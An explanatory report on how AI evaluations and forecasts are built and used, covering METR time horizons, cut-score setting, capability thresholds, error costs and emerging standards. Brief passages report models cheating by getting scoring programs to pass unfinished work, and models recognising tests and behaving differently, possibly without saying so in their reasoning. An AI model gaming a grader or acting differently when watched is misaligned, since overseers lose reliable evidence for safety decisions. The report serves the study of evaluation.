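Governments and companies often have to plan before anyone can measure how AI affects people, so they try to forecast its effects from test scores. Such a forecast usually combines three inferences, each of which needs different evidence.

| Inference | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From scores to later scores on the same scale | Next year's best model will improve as much as this year's did | Earlier forecasts that came true, and a reason to expect the causes of the trend to continue |
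| From a score to success at real work | A model with this score can do most of a junior programmer's tasks | Results on tasks that people needed done, for models with a range of scores |
| From success at work to an effect on society | Companies will hire fewer junior programmers | Studies with a comparison group, and evidence about who adopts the model and what limits its use |

A smooth trend in scores is evidence only for predicting more scores.

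### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes one of the trends that forecasters cite most, the trend in AI models' time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

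The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. It had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and used an expert's value instead. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

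ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = slope × log₂(50% horizon ÷ task length)

Task length is the time a human takes to complete the task. The chance of success, P, follows the formula of item response theory with task length in place of difficulty, so P is 50% when the task length equals the horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported from METR's results that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope of about 0.56 per doubling of task length. It predicts that GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 94% chance of completing a five-minute one.

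The curve gives the average chance of success on tasks of a certain length, but individual tasks vary a lot. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it would need something like a 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

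The method appeals to forecasters because ordinary benchmarks become too easy as AI systems improve. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet written benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. Task length, measured in hours of human work, has no upper limit, so one chart can include both GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and systems that write complex programs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, as calling the method "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

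### Which trend to extend

METR's first paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. On the current version of the tasks, released in January (METR, 2026), the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. The last two columns of this table are simple arithmetic that assumes a work month of 167 hours.

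| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from a 16-hour horizon to a work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The choice of row depends on why growth accelerated, which the data don't show. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, put the recent pace at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, developers were spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share could not keep growing so fast. This reasoning is a better basis for a forecast than the line alone, because a line through past scores can't show when training methods will change. Such a change is why Cobbe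 and colleagues' forecast for GSM8K failed.

It soon became hard to check such forecasts against METR's chart. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had already noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model passes nearly every task, the curve's 50% point lies beyond most of them, and its position depends on a few results on the longest tasks.

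Those few results can also depend on how evaluators score runs in which a model cheats, for example by getting the scoring program to pass work it hasn't done. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take more than a year of progress to cover even at the fastest doubling time in the table.

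### What a doubling means

Errors in the horizons don't necessarily distort the trend. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis is a blog post with code mostly written by AI. It could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend.

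Equal steps on the chart may still not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises an objection to the steps of the Epoch Capabilities Index that therefore applies to time horizons too.

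Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship will continue for tasks longer than those now available. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability, while if difficulty starts to rise more steeply, progress could appear to stall.

The trend also depends on the kind of task. METR finds exponential growth in other domains too, but with very different horizons. *Think Fast* (2026) applied the method to models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days depending on the category, though these estimates are noisy. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used mathematical programming problems, concludes that such horizons summarise results on one benchmark and are not fixed properties of a model.

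### From test tasks to paid work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do an eight-hour working day. The people it timed knew little about the project beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee might need far less time for the same work. Compared with most jobs, its tasks also have clearer instructions and results that a program can more easily check. Agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole.

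Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how well AI will do on it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time did little to predict AI's success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR itself found only a low correlation between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos.

Other researchers have based evaluations on paid work instead. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, contains tasks such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet, written by professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When GDPval came out, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a few weeks later, uses 240 projects that clients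 had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Both results describe models from 2025 that developers have since replaced, but the gap between them still shows how much the answer depends on which paid work the evaluators choose. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one request, so it doesn't test finding out what a client wants or revising a draft. The Remote Labor Index covers longer projects but also excludes those that need discussion with the client or teamwork.

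Developers have begun to publish figures on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks are much closer to real work than METR's, but OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If researchers learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

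METR's formula gives a rough way to convert these figures into time horizons. A curve through the middle of each of the two task-length ranges puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These are extrapolations from two points, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest task in either range. Still, they suggest that progress can look fast or slow depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses, although METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks.

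Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam estimates that the horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap probably comes from the units. Naam notes that an expert may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, and a correction of that size would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about three. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which is more serious because no fixed correction can explain it. This finding is also the least certain, since it depends on a few months of data from companies that choose their own tasks and methods.

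### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures this together with how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. A forecast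 of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. People who work on these measurements have underestimated it too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR looked back after one month at predictions for the whole year and found those about software engineering much too conservative.

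Forecasts that looked too bold have sometimes come close. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* took the model's 25-minute time horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against AI 2027's fastest projection, which by the commenter's reading required about four hours by the end of 2025. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the projection was only a few months early. But he calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. Its writers had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot.

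A good record of predictions can help validate the measure itself. Nguyen and Fithian hid some groups of related tasks, fitted their curves to the rest and predicted which of the hidden tasks each system would solve. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Human time couldn't help predict results on new tasks if it had nothing to do with difficulty for AI, so the test is strong evidence that time horizons measure something real about software tasks. It doesn't show whether this holds for other work, because the hidden tasks came from the same collection.

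Agreement between different measures has the same limit. Naam reports that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so one is easy to forecast from the other. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, some of this agreement may come from a shared method, since both measures depend heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check.

### From better scores to effects on society

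Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can check success, such as coding and mathematics. Scores on these tasks may therefore improve steadily, and forecasters may predict them well, while performance on harder-to-check work may improve more slowly. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

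This difference matters most for forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported, also in November, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough estimate that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR says an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real gain, but could also understate it if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

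Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" is important because getting from the report to that forecast requires assuming that faster progress on checkable tasks carries over to choosing research directions, and that nothing else slows the process down. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the study. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

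Forecasts about jobs and markets depend on what people do as well as what AI can do. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to estimate when agents will manage tasks that take a skilled person a week, a month or a year. It checks the method by fitting the trend to earlier models and comparing the predictions with later models' results. It states that this check can't show when customers will stop buying software and build their own. The timing depends on prices, trust and the effort of maintaining the software, none of which METR's tasks measure. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found among programmers are a reason to expect delays even where AI does the work well.

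## When is a measurement good enough to base a decision on?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to choose, whereas someone forecasting the effects of AI can give a range. Schools and licensing bodies use a cut score, the point on a scale at which the decision changes, to turn scores into decisions. If the pass mark on a nursing exam is 60, a candidate with 60 may practise and one with 59 may not, although the two hardly differ.

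Even a perfectly valid and reliable exam can't show how much a nurse needs to know. Deciding that is the last inference in Kane's argument-based approach, and it requires a judgement about the job. Zieky and Perie (2006), in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, therefore want policymakers to start by specifying why they are setting a cut score.

### Angoff's method

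In 1971 William Angoff, a psychologist at the testing organisation ETS, described one of the best-known ways to make that judgement, mostly in a footnote. The organisers first choose judges who know the work. The testing company Assessment Systems suggests experienced assistants, nurses and physicians from different parts of the country for a medical assistants' certificate. The judges then agree on a description of the minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. The method depends on this borderline candidate, according to Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014).

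Next, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Questionmark, which sells exam software, warns that judges often discuss what the candidate should be able to do. The method requires an estimate of what the candidate would actually do, so even a question on a vital subject may get an estimate of 40%.

This invented example has three judges and a five-question exam.

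| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Each judge's total is the score that judge expects the borderline candidate to get. The average of the totals is the cut score, here 3 out of 5. Ricker treats the standard deviation of the judges' totals (0.36 here) as the standard error of the cut score. The usual formula for the standard error of an average divides this by √3, which gives 0.21. Either way, a wide spread means a different panel could easily have chosen a different cut score.

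Some organisers hold a second round in which the judges see one another's estimates and sometimes how many candidates would have passed. Questionmark finds that second ratings often move towards the average. This reduces outliers, but it also makes agreement after the second round weak evidence that the cut score is right.

Measurement error also causes mistakes when scores are near the cutoff. If the pass mark on a 100-question exam is 60, a candidate who would average 65 over many similar exams will fail about one time in eight.

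The method is hard to transfer to AI because it relies on judges knowing what a borderline candidate is like. Nursing examiners have met many barely competent nurses, but nobody has comparable experience of barely safe AI models. Zieky and Perie also list the contrasting groups method, in which judges sort test-takers into competent and not competent and then compare the two groups' scores. For AI, that would require a group of models already known to be dangerous.

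### Thresholds written in words

AI developers seldom use a single cut score for their most serious safety decisions. They describe a capability in words, then judge from tests and other evidence whether a model has it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

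In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named Astra its first model at that level. It still released the model, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. The designation therefore changed the safeguards and who had access, whereas failing a licensing exam keeps a candidate out of the profession altogether.

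Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It has been cautious about the lower risk. In May 2025, under an earlier version of its policy, it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established this. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

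Both findings can be true, because helping a capable team is different from helping it make something new. But the decision depends on how Anthropic's staff interpret "significant" and "novel", and outsiders can't recalculate it the way they could recalculate an Angoff cut score.

Unlike benchmarks, verbal thresholds don't become too easy, and they let a panel consider a laboratory trial, a red-teaming report and an expert's doubts together. A developer could keep these advantages and still borrow from the Angoff method. Each panel member would write down a probability that the model has the capability before hearing the others, and the developer would publish the spread of these estimates.

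It would also help to decide beforehand what will follow from each result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats evaluation as part of running a system and ties results to decisions to deploy it, roll it back or escalate a problem. It warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software rather than a lack of capability. Such failures are a particular danger with capability thresholds, because they make the model look safer. A student has good reason to do well on an exam, but a developer may have little reason to find out how well its model can do on a test of dangerous skills.

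### What a mistake costs

Suppose 10 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so only one flagged model in three is dangerous. The test is still informative, because only one of the 73 models it doesn't flag (1.4%) is dangerous.

The proportion of dangerous models matters as much as the quality of the test. If only 1% of models were dangerous, a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would flag 9 dangerous models and 198 harmless ones in every 1,000, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

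Evaluators can't reduce both kinds of error at once by moving the threshold; they need a better test. This table compares three thresholds for one imaginary test on 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
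|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 99% of dangerous, 50% of harmless) | 0.1 | 45 | 45.2 | 46 | 50 |
| Middle (flags 90% and 20%) | 1 | 18 | 20 | 28 | 68 |
| High (flags 60% and 5%) | 4 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 44.5 | 204.5 |

The high threshold does the least total harm if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle one if it is between 4.5 and 30 times as bad, and the low one if it is more than 30 times as bad. People who agree completely about the test can therefore want different thresholds because they disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

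For a single model, the rule is to act when:

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a capability is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about 2%. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a capability is following this kind of rule, though without the numbers.

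How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to flagged models. If they only get a closer examination, false alarms do little harm and the threshold can be low. If evaluators give the 27 flagged models a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, it will flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 4 of the 18 harmless ones, so roughly 70% of the remaining flags will be right. Real tests often share sources of error, such as the same judge or type of question, and then the second test adds less.

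The two kinds of error also harm different people, since the developer bears most false alarms through delays and lost sales, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the parties who build and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting the evaluations used to govern it. Even an honest company would tend to prefer a higher threshold for raising an alarm than the public would.

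### When a measure becomes a target

These calculations assume that the test's error rates stay the same once decisions depend on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when the authorities relied on them for control. Similarly, Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had worked with Fiske on convergent and discriminant evidence, thought that the more people used a social indicator for decisions, the more they would corrupt it, and the more it would distort the process it was supposed to monitor. School tests may be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but if teachers aim at the scores, the tests become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

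Suppose developers in the example above train their models on material resembling the test, and the test now flags only 45% of dangerous models. The number of flagged models falls from 27 to about 22, which a regulator might take as a sign that models are becoming safer. But 5.5 dangerous models now pass, and they make up 7.1% of the models that pass, up from 1.4%.

Chowdhury and Kumar say in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that leaderboards encourage cherry-picked results and models tuned to the test. People can also cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, perhaps without anyone intending the deception. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in May that outside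 evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect this, since the model may not mention the test in its written reasoning.

### Access for outside evaluators

Leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. That would fix a weakness in external evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

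Access alone doesn't give an evaluator a finding, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, lists five conditions. One is access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The others are independent evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on their findings, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and results, and protection from retaliation.

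In a discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter dismissed complaints about people moving between companies and evaluation groups, but took more seriously the worry that evaluators who speak out could lose access to models in retaliation.

Even independent evaluators with full access have to work out which claims their results support. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on her training as a biochemist to recommend asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Likewise, a model's ability to find errors that researchers inserted into a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Batalis says that knowing which conclusions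 are inferences helps people choose the next experiment, and she doesn't mean this as a criticism of evaluations.

Her example matters for decisions because thresholds for biological weapons concern the help a model gives real people. A panel that treats success at finding planted errors as proof of such help is making an inference, and the trial with novices in Boston gives reason to check it.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The claims determine what access evaluators need. This approach could miss a danger the company has made no claim about, so evaluators need the freedom to add their own claims. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

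### Oversight by measurement or by inquiry

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. They argue that AI oversight relies mainly on measurement, and that the measuring tools belong to the same competitive system as the models. Benchmark results feed back into training, so developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators look for. A better benchmark will decay too. They accept that measurement has value but call it "inherently unstable".

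Gasser and colleagues propose three principles. First, overseers should specify how people will make decisions, who will take part and what will count as evidence, rather than setting a target in advance. For a platform that maximises user engagement, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Second, overseers should use several measures that constrain one another, because a single score hides trade-offs, for example between safety and transparency. Third, they should study why a measure stopped working before replacing it. Gasser and colleagues also want a standing check on whether each metric still tracks its intended risk, and a sunset clause that makes a benchmark invalid unless someone revalidates it.

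Supporters of measurement accept much of the criticism. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, agrees that developers teach to the test, but says this makes comparisons difficult without making evaluations meaningless. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) also object to static benchmarks and one-off tests, and would replace them with continuing evaluation based on duties that existing law imposes. Brookings argues on its page about AI agents that any system of accountability depends on reliable ways to find out what AI systems can do. An inquiry into who is being harmed soon has to count the people harmed and compare them with others.

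The examples in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* partly support this reply. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road rather than in the official test. The Hubble telescope went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because, according to Gasser and colleagues, the contractor's instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. Both cases called for another measurement without the first one's fault, as Campbell and Fiske recommended in 1959. The standing check on metrics is instead a test of predictive validity, which needs data on outcomes.

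Gasser and colleagues also overstate how directly models adapt when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. That can be true when developers use a benchmark to reward a model in training, but testing a finished model doesn't change it, and evaluators can keep the questions secret. Benchmarks also decay to different degrees. For example, the strongest models of mid-2024 did about as well on newly written school mathematics problems as on the famous ones.

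Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers three questions to ask about a claim, the test behind it and the evidence connecting them. An answer that is satisfactory this year may not hold next year, and few institutions are responsible for asking again. A sunset clause would force someone to do so, provided that the rules also cover what happens if a benchmark expires before anyone has revalidated or replaced it. Holding back every new model in the meantime would produce false alarms, and letting them all through would produce misses, so the regulator would have to weigh the harm from each before the clause took effect.

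## Who is turning these methods into shared standards?

A committee of psychologists introduced the term "construct validity" while writing the recommendations for test publishers that the American Psychological Association issued in 1954. Since 1966, the association has published joint standards with two others, one for education researchers and one for specialists in educational measurement. The latest edition is the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

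The main rule on validity in the *Standards* is that test developers should state how they intend people to interpret and use the scores, and give evidence for each interpretation. The associations can't punish anyone who ignores this rule, but American courts and government agencies consult the *Standards*, and universities teach them to future test developers. The testing profession also has common terms, data from large samples of test-takers, and a series of yearbooks, begun in 1938, that publishes independent reviews of commercial tests for buyers. AI evaluators have started work on equivalents of all of these, but most of that work is new and much of it is still in draft.

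### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from industries whose products people already trust. The first is to measure what matters in real use, before and after release. Drug developers test in stages and aircraft designers use simulations, but some harms appear only once many people use a product. An American database of reported vaccine side effects helped researchers discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Monitoring AI after release could similarly improve early tests. If evaluators found that users often misunderstood working code written by AI, they could start testing whether the code is easy to read.

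The second lesson is to keep revising what is measured. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driving lessons and licences. As deaths continued to rise, attention moved to seat belts and how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. European rules later extended the idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

The third is to invest in institutions. Harvey Wiley, an American government chemist, fed suspect food additives to volunteers known as the Poison Squad. The experiments took years and needed a central agency. Weidinger and colleagues place this work at the Food and Drug Administration after a 1938 law, but Wiley began it in 1902, decades before that law, at the Department of Agriculture, in a bureau that later became the FDA.

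They also credit the agency that regulates car safety, which grew out of a 1966 law, and cite an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. That count starts six years before the law, so the agency can't have been responsible for all of it.

### Drafts from NIST

The American standards agency NIST has produced much of the written guidance for AI. On January 30, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also hopes to help people who read evaluation reports before buying a system. The comment period closed on March 31. NIST does not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders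 can read them only if the commenters release them, as the Princeton researchers did with theirs, which asked for more attention to reliability. Other evaluators were still working from the January draft in July.

NIST later released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a way for organisations to build their own evaluations, and invited comments until October 6. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework has four stages, and the resulting tests produce data tied to the "measurement concepts of interest". Tailored tests should fit an organisation's needs better than a general benchmark, but results will be harder to compare between organisations.

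NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift, the help a system gives people, opened for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. "SI" evidently stands for "super intelligence", a term also used in the new name of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A measurement agency has reason to be careful with the term, because people define it in many ways and there is no agreed test for it.

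### The international network

A network of government institutes that evaluate AI has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

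In February 2026, the network's members published eight points of agreement, set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network this year. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. Evaluators should also check their results for errors and consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

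The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm;
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are short;
- how much to publish about tests of dangerous capabilities;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer-service application, rather than the model inside it.

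Members have since published papers on three of these questions, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those papers. Singapore's institute recommends building realistic test environments for whole systems and judging both the outcome and how the system reached it. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which results would change someone's decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. Canada's institute says evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

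### What the July document asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks that a program or another model can score.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and define what they are measuring, including what the definition leaves out. They should then document what each candidate benchmark is said to measure and whether it does, reading some of its questions where possible. They also check whether the questions are too easy or too hard, whether there are enough of them, and whether the model may have seen them in training.

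Evaluators next run experiments to find the prompts and settings that bring out the ability of interest. If they choose the prompt that scores highest on the final test questions, the result will be too high. The network therefore suggests trying ideas on two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the remaining ones, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score.

This protects against one error but increases sampling error. On a 500-question benchmark, the final score would come from roughly 100 to 150 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% interval would be about ±7 to ±9 points, compared with ±4 for the full set. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the benchmark.

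The network also advises evaluators to compare results from the small exploratory set with published scores, to catch faulty installations that make a model perform worse. This is harder with so few questions. A model that normally scores 80% will get three or fewer of five questions right about a quarter of the time, so five questions would reveal a complete breakdown but not a moderate loss.

Evaluators should keep full records of every question, answer and judgement, along with the model's version and settings. They should report uncertainty and look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online. If a model remarks that it is being tested, they should report that too.

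The network says it doesn't know which of these steps an evaluator short of money should skip, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Its July document also leaves out red teaming, agents, studies of how much AI helps people, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Guidance on agents is due next. The document therefore covers the kind of evaluation that is easiest to standardise and leaves most tests of harm for later.

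### Statistics and social science

The document includes several of the statistical methods from earlier sections, such as repeated runs, uncertainty intervals, calculations of how many questions a test needs, and checks of AI judges against a sample of human ratings. NIST's separate report on generalized accuracy, AI 800-3, is almost entirely statistical.

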